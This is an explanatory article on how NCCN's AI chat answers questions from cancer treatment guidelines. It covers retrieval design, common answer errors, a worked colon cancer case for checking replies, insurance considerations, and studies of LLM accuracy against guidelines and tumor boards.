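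Similarity search can also fail to distinguish exact terms, such as the names of two related drugs, so many systems add an ordinary keyword search. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind. The system split a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer into chunks of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words). Neighboring chunks overlapped by 64 tokens, which reduces the risk of cutting a recommendation in half. For each question, the system ranked the chunks once by cosine similarity and once by keywords.

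The team merged the two rankings using reciprocal-rank fusion, which gives a chunk 1/(60 + its rank) for each list and adds the two scores. A chunk that comes fifth on both lists scores 2/65, or about 0.031, which is higher than the 1/61 + 1/90, or about 0.028, for a chunk that comes first on one list and thirtieth on the other. A slower model then compared the top 20 chunks with the question again, and the best five went to the LLM. Vollmer and colleagues found that the relevant passages were among those five 92% of the time, a measure called recall. When the right passage is missing, the LLM has to decline, rely on its memory or answer from the wrong text.

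### Searching the text or following the graph

Cutting a PDF into chunks works well for prose but less well for a flowchart, because the cancer stage may be in one chunk and the treatment in another, several pages away. Developers have tried several ways to keep the stage and treatment together.

Ta and colleagues indexed each of 121 treatment nodes in the lung cancer guideline by the text of all the earlier nodes on the shortest path to it. The software compared the question with these path descriptions and returned the treatments at the end of the two paths that matched best.

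Tagging the text is another option. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) divided NCCN's colon and rectal cancer guidelines into chunks of about 256 tokens and tagged each with details such as the stage group and whether the cancer had spread. ChatGPT-5 helped draft the tags, and two oncologists reviewed them. The system combines filtering on these tags with similarity search. In the five-node guideline, a filter for stage IV would remove node 4 however similar its wording was to the question. The filter works only if the tag is right and the user has mentioned the stage.

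Geiger's prototype uses an LLM to choose a path through the nodes, rather than a similarity search over passages. The LLM picks the starting node that best matches the patient, then keeps picking the best match among the nodes that follow until it reaches the end or lacks the information to continue. This leaves a record of every choice, but one wrong choice near the start puts all the later ones on the wrong branch. Geiger built the unreviewed prototype in a few hours and put its accuracy at around 70–80%.

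The evidence on whether a graph works better than a text search is mixed. Zhou and Chen compared the two on 347 radiology cases, using three guidelines and the same LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The graph led to the right category or next step in 82.7% of cases and the text search in 80.1%, a difference of nine cases. The graph did better on thyroid nodules, where the category depends on several features at once (79.6% against 67.0%), but worse on masses near the ovary (78.6% against 84.6%).

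Zhou and Chen got their best result, 90.8%, by using the graph with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and writes no text. Jev answered one narrow question at a time, such as whether a lesion was smaller than 10 cm, and ordinary program code applied the guideline's "and" and "or" rules. This method suits tasks with a fixed list of outcomes. It is harder to apply to a chat, where users can ask anything, but a chat could choose a node this way before an LLM writes the answer.

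Ta and colleagues tested their system on 22 questions about lung cancer treatment drawn from ASCO's information for patients. It found a correct answer to 12 of them from the flowcharts and to 18 from the discussion section. The team blamed the flowcharts' lower score on their terse wording, which gives a search little to match. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an LLM wrote the answers from the discussion section, whereas the flowchart version only returned the treatment nodes.

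Software can also lose detail when it summarizes a graph. Mohammed, Mansoor and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Personalized Breast Cancer Treatment Plans*, tested two systems that their company, Mercurial AI, had built from NCCN's breast cancer guideline. In one, an LLM chose the relevant pages by title and the software retrieved each page's full contents. In the other, the software searched summaries of a graph. In the results table, the page system missed no treatments and the graph system missed four. The evidence is weak because the test was small and the abstract gives different figures from the table, but a summary would plausibly leave out exceptions.

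The most promising design probably uses the graph to find the right node and the full text to answer from. For node 5, the LLM would receive the path, the footnote and the paragraph of discussion that explains the recommendation. NCCN has all of this material, but it hasn't published its chat's search method, including whether the chat combines the graph and the text in this way.

### Writing the answer, adding links and declining

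Once the software has chosen its passages, it sends them to the LLM along with the question and its instructions. Selecting the right passages is useful even though current models can read very long documents and could be sent the whole guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models with clinical reference articles from *BMJ Best Practice* and found that they followed the guidance better when they received condensed excerpts than when they received full articles.

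The links can come from the LLM or from the software. An LLM that writes its own citations can get them wrong. If the software copies the address of the node it retrieved, the link will at least lead to a real place in the guideline. NCCN hasn't said which method it uses.

Some systems check the draft before the user sees it. Mohammed and colleagues had an LLM check each answer for gaps against a list of aspects of care. *SentryLine* (2026), which answers questions from ASCO's breast and prostate cancer guidelines, also verifies its answers, but with one weaker LLM it scored lower than a plain RAG system on a measure of factual accuracy. Checking doesn't fully make up for a weak model, so it would help outsiders to know which model NCCN chose.

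The system also has to detect when the guideline doesn't answer the question. Similarity search always finds a closest passage, even when nothing in the guideline applies. If the doctor asked about drug A with drug C, which the imaginary guideline never mentions, node 5 would probably still get a high score because most of the words match. Developers can set a minimum similarity, or instruct the LLM to decline unless the passages answer the question. A rule that is too strict makes the chat refuse questions it could have answered, while one that is too loose lets it answer a question about drug C with the recommendation for drug B.

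Sometimes the guideline has an answer but the question lacks a detail. If the doctor hadn't mentioned the spread to the liver, both node 4 and node 5 could be right. A good system would ask for the stage or give both answers with their conditions. Geiger's prototype stops at that point, whereas a system that takes the highest similarity score would pick one of the two nodes.

### What a restricted source fixes and what it leaves

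Restricting the chat to NCCN's guidelines nearly eliminates some errors. If the software supplies the links, the chat can't cite a journal article that doesn't exist. It also won't retrieve outside material, such as an outdated copy of a guideline from someone's website.

But the restriction applies to what the software retrieves, and the LLM can still draw on what it learned in training. For example, it may add a dose from its training data that the passage doesn't mention. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite earlier research in which models kept using outdated information even when the prompt contained newer guidance. Vollmer and colleagues found that retrieval greatly reduced invented or contradictory content but did not eliminate it.

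Other errors can occur even if every word comes from the guideline. For the patient with stage IV cancer, the correct answer is to give drugs A and B until the cancer grows, but leave out drug B if she has severe kidney disease. The table shows four ways to get this wrong.

| Error | Possible answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong node | Give drugs A and B for 6 months. | This is node 4, for stage II |
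| Dropped condition | Give drugs A and B until the cancer grows. | The exception for kidney disease is missing |
| Faulty paraphrase | Give drugs A and B until the cancer shrinks. | Treatment would stop as soon as it worked |
| Merged branches | Give drugs A and B for 6 months or until the cancer grows, whichever comes first. | Neither node contains this rule |

All four answers read well, and each could come with a working link. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) reports that an oncologist reviewing AI-written recommendations found citation errors even in answers from high-performing systems. Citing a source that doesn't support the claim makes an answer look better founded than it is.

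When a model picks the wrong node, the cause is often a small difference in wording. In 11 of Zhou and Chen's thyroid cases, the report described "ill-defined margins" or an "irregular shape". The model treated these as "irregular margins", a separate criterion, and followed a higher-risk branch. Cancer guidelines also contain terms that are easy to confuse. "Locally advanced" usually means that a tumor has grown into nearby tissue, while "advanced" often means that it has spread to distant organs.

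A condition can disappear at two points. The search may miss the footnote because it is in a different chunk, or the LLM may receive it and leave it out to keep the answer short. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) counts an omission as critical if it materially changes the scope, conditions, strength or interpretation of a recommendation, as omitting the kidney footnote would.

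The same study has separate categories for a wrong threshold, a wrong dose or schedule, and wrong strength or certainty, all errors that a paraphrase can introduce. The last is a particular risk with NCCN's labels. "NCCN recommends this regimen" fairly summarizes a preferred, category 1 option but overstates a category 2B option that is useful only in certain circumstances.

The LLM merges branches partly because developers give it several passages to reduce the chance of missing the right one. Nodes 4 and 5 are so similar that a search that finds one will usually find the other as well. Unless each passage includes its stage, the LLM may treat them as two versions of the same advice and combine them, even though they apply to different patients.

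## Asking a question and checking the answer

A user can catch most of these errors by comparing the chat's answer with the guideline. The procedure has seven steps, and the Navigator has a control for most of them.

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| 1. State the facts on which the guideline branches | Filters, whose criteria suggest which facts matter |
| 2. Ask about one decision at a time | The chat |
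| 3. Open the linked node | The link in the answer, or the search box and table of contents |
| 4. Read the branch above the node and its footnotes | Blue back arrow, hidden-paths icon, footnote asterisk |
| 5. Note both categories | E icon for evidence and consensus, P icon for preference |
| 6. Check the version and date | PDF icon at the top of the page |
| 7. Save or print | Chat history and print options |

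The help page on which NCCN describes most of these controls predates the chat, so some buttons may have moved.

In this imaginary case, a surgeon has removed a stage III colon cancer from a 72-year-old woman. Her oncologist has to decide which drugs to give her as adjuvant treatment, meaning treatment to reduce the risk that the cancer will come back. The case is not treatment advice, and the chat replies quoted below are illustrations, not output from NCCN's tool.

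### The facts that decide the treatment

Stage III means the cancer has reached lymph nodes near the colon but not distant organs. In the guideline, the choice of regimen also depends on the depth of the tumor, the number of affected lymph nodes and the result of a test of the tumor's DNA repair.

The pathologist who examines the removed tissue reports the tumor's depth as a T number. A T1 tumor has grown into the layer just beneath the colon's lining, T2 into the muscle, and T3 through the muscle into the surrounding tissue. A T4 tumor has broken through the colon's outer surface or grown into another organ. N1 usually means that one to three lymph nodes contain cancer, and N2 means that four or more do.

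Cells use mismatch repair to correct copying errors in their DNA. When it fails, errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites. Reports describe a tumor with this failure as mismatch repair deficient (dMMR) or microsatellite instability-high (MSI-H), and the guideline treats the two terms as equivalent. About 15% of colorectal cancers have this instability, according to *Duration of FOLFOX Adjuvant Chemotherapy in High-Risk Stage II and Stage III*. The rest are mismatch repair proficient (pMMR).

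The branches appear in an openly available Polish edition of NCCN's *Colon Cancer* (2025), based on the 2024 US guideline. The Polish committee changed some treatment lengths, but a trial protocol, *mFOLFIRINOX versus mFOLFOX 6 as adjuvant treatment for high-risk stage III colon*, gives the lengths NCCN recommends. OncLive reports the regimens that NCCN later added for dMMR tumors.

| Tumor | Preferred regimens after surgery |
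|---|---|
| pMMR, T1–3 and N1 (low-risk) | CAPOX for 3 months, or FOLFOX for 3 to 6 months |
| pMMR, T4 or N2 (high-risk) | CAPOX for 3 to 6 months, or FOLFOX for 6 months |
| dMMR, low-risk or high-risk | FOLFOX or CAPOX, each with atezolizumab (added in 2025) |

FOLFOX combines fluorouracil (5-FU), leucovorin and oxaliplatin, all given into a vein. CAPOX replaces the first two with capecitabine, a tablet the body converts into fluorouracil. Atezolizumab is an immunotherapy that helps immune cells attack the tumor.

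Treatment length matters because oxaliplatin damages nerves, often causing numbness in the hands and feet. In the trials that NCCN cites, 3% of patients had severe nerve damage after three months of either regimen, compared with 9% after six months of CAPOX and 16% after six months of FOLFOX. According to the *ASO Practice Guidelines Series*, a pooled analysis of more than 12,000 patients found three months of CAPOX no worse than six for low-risk stage III cancer, within a margin set in advance. The analysis did not establish the same for FOLFOX.

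The imaginary patient has a T3 tumor with cancer in 2 of 18 lymph nodes, so she is in the low-risk group. Her tumor is dMMR, which adds atezolizumab to the options. If it were pMMR, three months of CAPOX would be a preferred option. With a T4 tumor or four affected nodes, the range for CAPOX would be three to six months.

### From a vague question to a better one

Suppose the oncologist types, "What chemo for stage III colon cancer?" The chat might reply, "After surgery, NCCN recommends CAPOX for 3 months or FOLFOX for 3 to 6 months." This is correct for a low-risk pMMR tumor, but it leaves out the immunotherapy that the guideline now prefers for this patient. Before using the reply, the oncologist would have to check which tumor depth, lymph node involvement and mismatch repair status it applies to.

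A better question includes those facts: "A 72-year-old patient had a colon cancer completely removed, with no drug treatment before surgery. The cancer is T3, N1 (2 of 18 nodes positive) and mismatch repair deficient, with no distant spread. Which adjuvant regimens does the current guideline list, and what are the category of evidence and category of preference for each?"

The chat might then reply: "Preferred options are FOLFOX with atezolizumab and CAPOX with atezolizumab, both category 2A. Capecitabine alone and 5-FU alone are category 2B. A benefit from adding oxaliplatin has not been proven in patients aged 70 or older." The oncologist can check each part against the guideline:

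- Is the linked node on the dMMR branch, under T1–3 and N1?
- Do the regimens have the labels that the reply gives them?
- Does the age footnote apply to these regimens?

The question should include "no drug treatment before surgery" because some patients with dMMR tumors receive immunotherapy before surgery, and the guideline covers that decision on a different page. The patient's name and date of birth don't affect the answer and should be left out.

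Asking which regimens the guideline lists is better than asking "Should she have CAPOX?", because LLMs tend to go along with a suggestion in the question. The list may also include alternatives the oncologist hadn't considered.

Each decision in her follow-up care needs its own question. A question about chemotherapy, scans and aspirin together needs an answer drawn from at least three places, and the reply may link to only one of them. It may also leave out the condition on taking aspirin. According to The ASCO Post's *2026 NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology*, the 2026 guideline recommends 100 to 162 mg a day for three years after stage II or III colorectal cancer if the tumor has an alteration in the PIK3CA pathway, a set of genes involved in cell growth.

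The aspirin question also needs a test result that the chemotherapy question didn't. *Integrating Lifestyle Interventions and Molecular Profiling into Early-Stage CRC Care* (Biese, 2026) reports that the guideline now recommends molecular testing for all stage II and III tumors, and that only patients with the mutation benefit from aspirin. If this patient's result isn't back yet, the question should include that. A good reply would then explain that aspirin's benefit depends on the mutation and recommend the test, without a yes or no on aspirin.

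Users can ask follow-up questions in the same conversation, but they should still repeat the facts that the answer depends on. For example, "What scans after surgery for stage III colon cancer?" is a better question than "What about scans?"

### Comparing the answer with the guideline

The link in the answer should open the node the answer came from. The first thing to check there is the branch, because nodes on different branches can look almost the same. The 2024 colon guideline had separate pages for adjuvant treatment of pMMR and dMMR tumors, but for stage III, both listed the same two risk groups, regimens and treatment lengths. A chat that linked to the pMMR page for this patient would still have given the right drugs. After the 2025 change, an answer based on the pMMR page would omit atezolizumab.

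The blue arrow goes back one step at a time. At each step, the user can compare the choice on the screen with the patient's facts (colon cancer, after surgery, dMMR, T1–3 and N1) and use the hidden-paths icon to see the alternatives. The Clear button removes selections left over from an earlier patient. The user can also zoom out to the whole algorithm.

If the link doesn't work or opens the wrong place, the user can search for the regimen. Quotation marks restrict the search to exact matches, so it helps to know NCCN's spelling. For example, the colon guideline uses "CAPEOX", while many doctors and journals write "CAPOX", and an exact search for "CAPOX" could miss the regimen.

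Footnotes need a separate check. In the Navigator, an asterisk at the bottom of the page opens them, and clicking on a footnote shows where it applies. On the 2024 page for dMMR tumors, letters beside the low-risk regimens lead to two notes. One refers to a separate page on the principles of adjuvant therapy. The other is the warning that a benefit from adding oxaliplatin to fluorouracil has not been proven in patients aged 70 or older.

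That footnote gives this 72-year-old's oncologist a reason to discuss whether oxaliplatin is worth the risk of nerve damage, though it doesn't rule the drug out. The high-risk regimens also have a note to consider radiation if a T4 tumor has grown into a fixed structure. That note doesn't apply to this patient, and a reply that mentioned it would suggest that the chat had used the wrong risk group.

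The user should then find the evidence and preference labels on the node. The E and P icons at the bottom of the page open their definitions. A recommendation with no evidence label is category 2A.

One line of a guideline can also contain two categories. For follow-up after stage II or III colon cancer, the 2024 guideline recommends a CT scan every 6 to 12 months for five years. A yearly scan is category 2A, but more frequent scanning is category 2B. A reply of "CT every 6 to 12 months, category 2A" would leave out the panel's weaker agreement on more frequent scans.

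The answer's wording should also be as tentative as the guideline's. According to OncLive's summary, the 2025 guideline uses the word "consider" for adjuvant drug treatment of low-risk stage III dMMR disease. "NCCN recommends FOLFOX with atezolizumab" would therefore overstate the panel's advice for this patient, even though the regimen is preferred among the options.

### Why the version and date matter

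Version 2.2025 of NCCN's colon guideline is dated March 2025. Version 3.2025 followed in April and Version 5.2025 in October, so a printout made in the spring could have been three versions behind by autumn.

The 2024 guideline's preferred regimens for this patient were FOLFOX and CAPOX without immunotherapy. Version 5.2025 lists each combined with atezolizumab as a preferred, category 2A option for stage III dMMR tumors. It also lowers capecitabine alone and 5-FU alone from category 2A to 2B.

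The change followed the ATOMIC trial, which randomly assigned 712 patients with stage III dMMR colon cancer to FOLFOX with atezolizumab or to a control group (Grossi, 2026, *FDA Approves IV, Subcutaneous Atezolizumab for dMMR Colon Cancer*). The atezolizumab group received 12 cycles of the combination over about six months, then atezolizumab alone for six more months. After three years, 86.3% of that group were alive without a recurrence, about 10 percentage points more than in the control group (76.2%), which had FOLFOX alone, according to ecancer's *Atezolizumab plus chemo after surgery shows benefit for stage III dMMR colon*.

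The oncologist can also check the reply against the trial's schedule. If the chat suggested "CAPOX with atezolizumab for 3 months" for this patient, it might have combined the new regimen with the treatment length for pMMR tumors. The current node would show whether the panel had approved the 3-month course.

To check the version, the user can open the full guideline with the PDF icon in the NCCN Navigator and read the version number and date on any page. US editions also list what changed from the previous version. According to The ASCO Post, NCCN has said it will keep the PDF and the Navigator equally up to date, so a difference between them is worth reporting to NCCN.

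A guideline's date alone can mislead. The Polish edition is dated 8 April 2025, but its version number is 5.2024, and by then the US guideline was at Version 2.2025 or later. The Polish committee also changed the length of FOLFOX treatment for low-risk patients to six months, whereas NCCN allows three to six. Anyone who finds an NCCN guideline through a web search should check its edition, version number and date.

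Answers in the chat history can go out of date in the same way. If a treatment decision has been delayed by several weeks, asking again is safer than reusing the old answer.

### Signs of a bad answer

Each reply in the table is an invented answer about the 72-year-old patient.

| Failure | Illustrative reply | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | "Give CAPOX for 3 months." | The branch above the node includes pMMR, which neither the question nor the reply mentioned |
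| An overlooked footnote | "FOLFOX with atezolizumab is preferred." | A letter beside the regimen leads to a condition, such as age, that the reply leaves out |
| An "other recommended" option presented as preferred | "NCCN recommends capecitabine for 6 months." | The reply gives no category, and the node lists the drug below the preferred regimens |
| An outdated version | "Capecitabine alone is category 2A." | The current node has a different label or a regimen that the reply lacks |
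| A question the guideline does not answer | "CAPOX with atezolizumab will work better for her than FOLFOX with atezolizumab." | The node lists both as preferred and does not compare them |

A missing fact is easy to overlook because the reply can match a real node word for word. To help find it, the user can ask the chat which further facts would change its answer. The chat might mention mismatch repair, but it could also leave something out, so the user still has to read the branch.

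The reply with the mislabeled option is misleading because it mentions only six months of capecitabine, even if every word of it is true. That regimen is in the guideline and could suit a patient who can't tolerate oxaliplatin. Asking for all the listed regimens with their categories makes this kind of reply less likely.

In the last example, both atezolizumab regimens are preferred, and ATOMIC doesn't show which is better because it used only FOLFOX. The choice might depend on whether the patient would rather have tablets or infusions. If the chat still says one regimen is better, the user should look on the linked node for a sentence that supports the claim, and disregard the claim if there is none.

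Sometimes the answer is in another guideline. For side effects of atezolizumab, the colon guideline refers readers to a separate NCCN guideline on managing the toxic effects of immunotherapy. The chat could report that the colon guideline has no answer even though NCCN has published one elsewhere, so it is worth asking again without naming a guideline.

### Printing a recommendation for a patient or an insurer

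A printout should include the node, the branch above it, the footnotes, the version and the date. A printed chat answer can go with it as an explanation, but it isn't the panel's text. Anyone with a free account can open the PDF and print the relevant pages.

Patients may find the flowchart hard to follow. The Navigator links to patient resources, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *NCCN Launches Interactive NCCN Guidelines Navigator*. A clinician can also mark the patient's branch on the printed page and give her the free patient booklet. The booklet's date needs checking too, because one edition of NCCN's colon cancer booklet was based on Version 1.2024, from January 2024, and predates the use of atezolizumab after surgery. A patient who compared that booklet with her treatment plan could reasonably wonder why they differed.

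A patient can also use the printout to prepare for an appointment. In this case, the most useful question would be whether the laboratory has tested the tumor for mismatch repair, since the result affects the choice of drugs and the length of treatment.

US insurers often require a clinic to get approval before starting treatment with an expensive cancer drug, a process called prior authorization. The insurer normally checks first whether the FDA has approved the drug for the patient's condition. If it hasn't, the use is "off-label", and the insurer looks for support in a recognized drug compendium, a reference work that lists accepted uses for each drug.

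NCCN's compendium is one of these. According to NCCN's *Drugs and Biologics Compendium User Guide*, subscribers can print or save the record for one use of a drug and look up uses that NCCN no longer recommends. The record is better evidence for an insurer than a chat answer because it gives the drug, the condition and the category in the form the insurer's policy refers to.

Medicare covers cancer drugs for their FDA-approved uses and for off-label uses that a recognized compendium supports. Medicare treats an NCCN category of 1 or 2A as support and category 3 as a reason not to accept the use. Its rules don't place category 2B in either group, so the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims may look at published studies. Private insurers set their own rules, and only some pay for 2B uses.

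Version 5.2025 listed atezolizumab for stage III dMMR colon cancer in October 2025, but the FDA (2026) did not approve that use until 8 October 2026. For about a year, the use was off-label, and a clinic seeking insurance coverage could cite the category 2A recommendation. It can now also cite the drug's label, which covers atezolizumab with oxaliplatin and a fluoropyrimidine (such as 5-FU or capecitabine).

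The clinic still has to show that the recommendation applies to this 72-year-old by sending the pathology report with the T and N numbers and the mismatch repair result. If the tumor were pMMR, neither the FDA approval nor this NCCN recommendation would support atezolizumab after surgery.

The lower category for capecitabine alone and 5-FU alone probably makes little difference to payment, because both drugs are FDA-approved for colon cancer and available as inexpensive generics. A category 2B rating is more likely to affect payment for an off-label use of a new drug, so the clinic should check the insurer's policy before treatment starts.

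The clinic should keep a copy of the guideline page it used for the decision. If the insurer questions the claim months later, the current version may have different regimens or categories, but the saved page will show what NCCN recommended at the time.

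## What studies show about accuracy

NCCN has published no accuracy results for its AI chat, and outside researchers have had little time to test it since the launch. The closest evidence comes from studies of other AI systems that answered questions about cancer treatment. Several of those systems could draw on the text of NCCN's guidelines. The studies measure different things, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

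Fidelity to the guideline is the share of answers that match its recommendations. This measure is closest to NCCN's own claims, since the chat is meant to report only the guidelines.

A tumor board is a hospital meeting where a patient's surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a treatment. Agreement with a tumor board is the share of answers that match the board's plan. These doctors can consider details that a guideline can't include, such as how frail the patient is, what she wants and which drugs the hospital can get.

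The system benefits patients if they live longer or have fewer side effects because their doctors used it. Measuring that benefit requires a trial that compares patients whose doctors had the system with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

Suppose a chat lists FOLFOX with atezolizumab for the 72-year-old with dMMR colon cancer. The answer is faithful to the guidelines because NCCN lists that regimen as preferred. But her tumor board might decide against oxaliplatin because she already has numb feet from diabetes. The chat would then get full marks for fidelity and none for agreement with the board, and neither score would measure which plan was better for her.

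### Early tests with and without guideline text

The first studies tested what models had learned in training. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023) found that 34.3% of GPT-3.5's responses included advice that conflicted with NCCN guidelines. The wrong treatments usually appeared alongside correct ones, which made them harder to spot.

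Ferber, Wiest and colleagues (2024) found that giving GPT-4 guideline text raised the share of correct statements from 57% to 84% (*GPT-4 for Information Retrieval and Comparison of Medical Oncology Guidelines*).

Brown, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test with NCCN's own text in *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer*. They asked 12 questions about the preferred treatment for advanced lung cancer with a particular genetic change, and reviewers gave each answer up to two points for agreement with NCCN. GPT-4 alone scored 17 out of 24, and four of its answers named a drug that NCCN did not list for that situation. When given written instructions and PDFs of the NCCN and ASCO guidelines, it scored 23 and named no such drug.

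A version with the instructions but no PDFs scored 22, so the PDFs may have added little, but that version could search the web and may have found the guidelines there. The percentages in the paper's text imply that the scores were reversed, with 23 points without the PDFs and 22 with them. A one-point difference on only 12 questions means little either way.

### Looking up a recommendation

Of the systems tested in recent studies, the one Vollmer and colleagues built from the German guideline on mouth cancer is the most similar to NCCN's chat. They tested each of five models on 50 questions, with and without a search of the guideline. Because they compared each model with itself, a difference in scores reflects the guideline text rather than the model's general ability.

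An AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers with reference answers, with no indication of which ones had used the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that contained made-up specifics.

| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucinations without guideline | Hallucinations with guideline |
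|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |

Across the five models, the share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose clearly in the three weaker models, but the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance. Those two had less room to improve because they already contained much of the guideline's information.

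The strong models did benefit on another 25 questions, which the team took directly from the guideline's recommendations. The guideline text raised GPT-5's accuracy on these questions by 0.64 points and DeepSeek's by 1.24. A strong model probably gains most when a question depends on the exact content of a recommendation, as many questions to NCCN's chat will.

The German guideline also dates from March 2021, so the models could have learned it in training. Retrieval may help more with the NCCN Guidelines than it did in this test, because they change several times a year and a model's training data can't include revisions published after its training ended.

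The main weakness is that the judges may have been biased. Three surgeons also scored the answers, but when asked to guess which ones had used the guideline, they were right 98.5% of the time. They may have scored those answers higher because they expected them to be better. The team therefore relied more on the AI judge, but had checked its scores against those of the same surgeons, so its scores could be biased in the same way.

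The measured hallucination rate also depends on who checks the answers and how. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged only 1.3% of the answers that Mistral had written without the guideline, whereas the AI judge later flagged 36%. In the second round, the surgeons flagged 16.5% of a set of answers and the judge flagged 18.2% of the same set. The fall in hallucinations is convincing because it was large in every model. The remaining 4% is a rough figure, equal to two answers in 50, and NCCN's chat may not have the same rate.

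Some of the remaining errors came from the search. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, its accuracy rose to 4.96 and the judge found no hallucinations. NCCN's structured data could reduce such errors if it leads the chat to the right node more reliably than searching a PDF.

A version of GPT-5 that was given the guideline still did worse on hard questions, which often needed several sections of it. The surgeons rated its answers 4.46 on easy questions and 3.54 on hard ones. Answers about a single recommendation are therefore likely to be better than answers about a case that draws on several pages.

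### Finding the right step for a patient

When a clinician describes a patient, the system must first identify which part of the guideline applies. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested nine models on this step in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026). They used software to turn the March 2026 versions of 69 NCCN guidelines into 1,586 questions, each about a patient at a particular node in a guideline. The models had no search tools, and a program scored their answers by fixed rules.

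Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 37.2% of its answers fully correct. GPT-5.5 scored 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 15.8%. For 35.7% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer. The best score varied widely by type of task.

| Task | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between options at one node | 920 | 49.7% |
| Name the evidence that would decide between pathways | 69 | 44.8% |
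| Ask for a missing fact about the patient | 348 | 24.1% |
| Choose the right pathway | 110 | 19.1% |
| Send the patient to another section of the guideline | 136 | 14.0% |

The scoring was strict. For example, a model that asked for more information had to name the same missing fact as the guideline. Still, two oncologists agreed with the program on 93% of the 245 verdicts they assessed. Two others reviewed the reference answers to 80 questions that no model had solved, and both rejected the answer for only two. Most of the low scores therefore reflect real mistakes. However, the models were released in April 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

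NCCN's chat should do much better at listing the options at a node, because it can read them from the guideline. Access to the text helps less with choosing a pathway, because the software still has to find the right node from the user's description. The low scores on choosing a pathway are a good reason to check the branch above the linked node.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made recommendations before they had the necessary facts on about 21% of the questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Gemini had become worse in this respect. The previous version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for more evidence 155 times, while the newer one did so only 4 times and also scored lower overall (15.8% against 23.0%). A chat could therefore become less accurate after its supplier updates the model, even if the guideline data stay the same.

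Zhang and colleagues also took 419 colorectal cancer cases from published reports and asked the models which drugs to give. They compared each answer with the treatment the patient's doctors had chosen, whether or not NCCN recommended it. The best model, GLM-5.1, matched the doctors' choice in 33.8% of cases. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that followed the guideline would often have been marked wrong. GLM-5 came third of the nine models on the NCCN questions but last in the study's ranking on the case reports.

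Unell and colleagues tested models on real lung cancer patients' records, which averaged about 55,000 characters. GPT-5 and o3 did best, but they matched the oncologists' treatment for only 36.4% of the 121 patients. The models had particular trouble working out a tumor's stage and recognizing when earlier care had departed from the guideline.

The oncologists did not always agree either. Two of them traced the same 11 patients through the guideline and reached the same treatment for seven (64%). Eleven patients are too few to set a firm ceiling on accuracy, but the disagreement shows that 100% is not a realistic target. Some of the models' apparent errors may also come from mistakes in the decision tree, which o3 extracted from the guideline and clinicians did not independently check.

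The models analyzed each patient ten times, and answers that a model repeated were usually more likely to be right. The correlation between consistency and correct treatment was 0.94 for GPT-5 at its medium setting but only 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1. The model behind NCCN's chat is unnamed, so users can't tell how much a repeated answer should reassure them.

Someone who types "T3, N1, dMMR, after surgery" into NCCN's chat has already read the record and staged the tumor, so the chat has an easier task than the models in this study. Its accuracy on such questions should therefore be higher than 36%. The study is more relevant to software that reads a patient's whole record and then looks for the right recommendation.

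### Agreement with tumor boards

Three studies from 2026 gave language models guideline text and compared their advice with the decisions of real tumor boards. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues) used cases from a hospital in Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues) used cases from a Turkish cancer center. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues) studied patients at a German hospital who had already had surgery.

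| Study | Patients | Models | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 151 with melanoma | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, with NCCN and European guidelines | Four oncologists | Judges disagreed with 6% to 21% of answers, depending on the model |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | 300 with colorectal cancer | Gemini 2.5 with a US government guideline; MedGemma without one | Two members of the board | Full agreement with the board in 82% of cases for Gemini and 57% to 62% for MedGemma |
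| Krollmann and colleagues | 30 with pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer | GPT-5.4 with guideline documents | One surgical oncologist | 70% concordance with German guidelines, the same as the board |

Krollmann and colleagues measured both fidelity to the German guideline and agreement with a board on the same 30 patients. GPT-5.4 analyzed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority answer. GPT-5.4 and the board each followed the guideline fully for 21 patients, but these were not always the same patients, so an answer could follow the guideline and still differ from the board's.

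| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 departed from it | 4 | 5 |

A system that followed the guideline perfectly would have disagreed with this board about nine of the 30 patients, so it could have scored at most 70% for full agreement with the board. To score higher, it would have had to depart from the guideline where the board did, which a chat that reports NCCN's recommendations should not do.

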